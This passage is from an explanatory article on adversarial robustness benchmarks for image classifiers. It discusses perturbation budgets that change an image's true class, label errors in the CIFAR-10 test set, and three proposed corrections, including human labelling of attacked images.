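The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 therefore breaks the assumption for at least a fifth of the digits. At 0.4, one certified defence is mathematically proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy. On the program's images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but for many of the images it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

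Robust training made this failure more common. On the successful images at 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Adversarial training trains a network to keep the same label under any change within the budget, even if the change alters the true class. This can also happen on CIFAR-10, where Bartoldson and colleagues show a ten-step training attack at 8/255 that turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The network was then trained to label that image a horse.

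Nobody seems to have counted how often changes of 8/255 alter what a CIFAR-10 image shows. The risk is clearer at larger epsilons. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and other work that used changes of 32/255 to move images from one class to another. Some defences are nevertheless trained at 32/255. High accuracy at such large epsilons may partly mean that the network keeps the original label even when the image now shows something else.

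### Wrong labels in the test set

Even without an attack, some CIFAR-10 labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to flag 275 of the 10,000 test images as possibly mislabelled and showed each one to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

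This left 54 errors, or 0.54% of the test set. For 18 of them, most workers agreed on the same alternative class. For four, most saw neither the given class nor the suggested one, and for the remaining 32 they reached no majority. The true number of errors may be higher, because nobody checked the images that the program didn't flag.

A classifier that answered as people do would lose at most 0.54 points to these known errors, so its ceiling would be about 99.5% even at ε = 0. It would lose only 0.18 points if it happened to match the given label on every image without an agreed alternative. Both figures are small beside the 7.3% of images that Bartoldson and colleagues call invalid, and neither should be added to it, because the same images may be counted twice. A good network usually gets a mislabelled image wrong even before an attack, so many of the 54 are probably among the 2,629, and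 some may be among the 727.

Label errors also affect every network's score in much the same way. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting them left the ranking of CIFAR-10 models unchanged. These errors matter most for claims about accuracy above 99.5%, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far lower.

### Three ways to correct the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. This is simple once the images have been labelled, but a fixed list would favour the network that produced it. Suppose a second network also scores 73.71%, but only 400 of the 727 listed images are among its failures. Removing the list takes away 327 of its correct answers, leaving it with 7,044 of 9,273, or 76.0%, compared with 79.5% for the first network. To avoid this bias, each network would need its own list, but the scores would then come from different sets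 of images.

Another approach is to set a separate ε for each image, just below the smallest change that alters its class. Tramèr and colleagues define this limit as:

ε*(x) = the smallest size of Δ for which people assign x + Δ to a different class

The limit ε*(x) might be 20 levels for a clear photograph of a truck and only five for a blurred frog. Using a separate limit for each image would fix the benchmark's first step directly, but no program can compute ε*(x), because its definition depends on human answers. A search that finds a class-changing perturbation at 12 levels shows only that the limit is no higher than 12.

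A better measure of distance wouldn't avoid the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. Lowering ε for every image is a cruder substitute, which would probably leave fewer invalid images but make the test easier.

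Collecting human labels for the attacked images takes more work but needs the fewest assumptions. The evaluator can score each answer against what people see, as in the last column of the table at the start of this section, which catches errors in both directions. At least five independent people should label each image, with "none of these" as an option and no feedback. Different people should label the clean and attacked versions. The sample must include images on which the attack failed. Including some images with random noise of 8 levels would show how much of the confusion comes from noise alone.

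Such a study would be inexpensive. Reznik and colleagues' participants made about 200 choices in a 20-minute session and earned $12 an hour. At that rate, five labels for both versions of the 2,629 images would cost about $520, and five for both versions of the whole test set about $2,000. Choosing among ten classes takes longer than choosing between two, so the cost might be two or three times as high. The labels would apply only to one network under one attack, so the method is better suited to checking claims of a new record than to routine tests.
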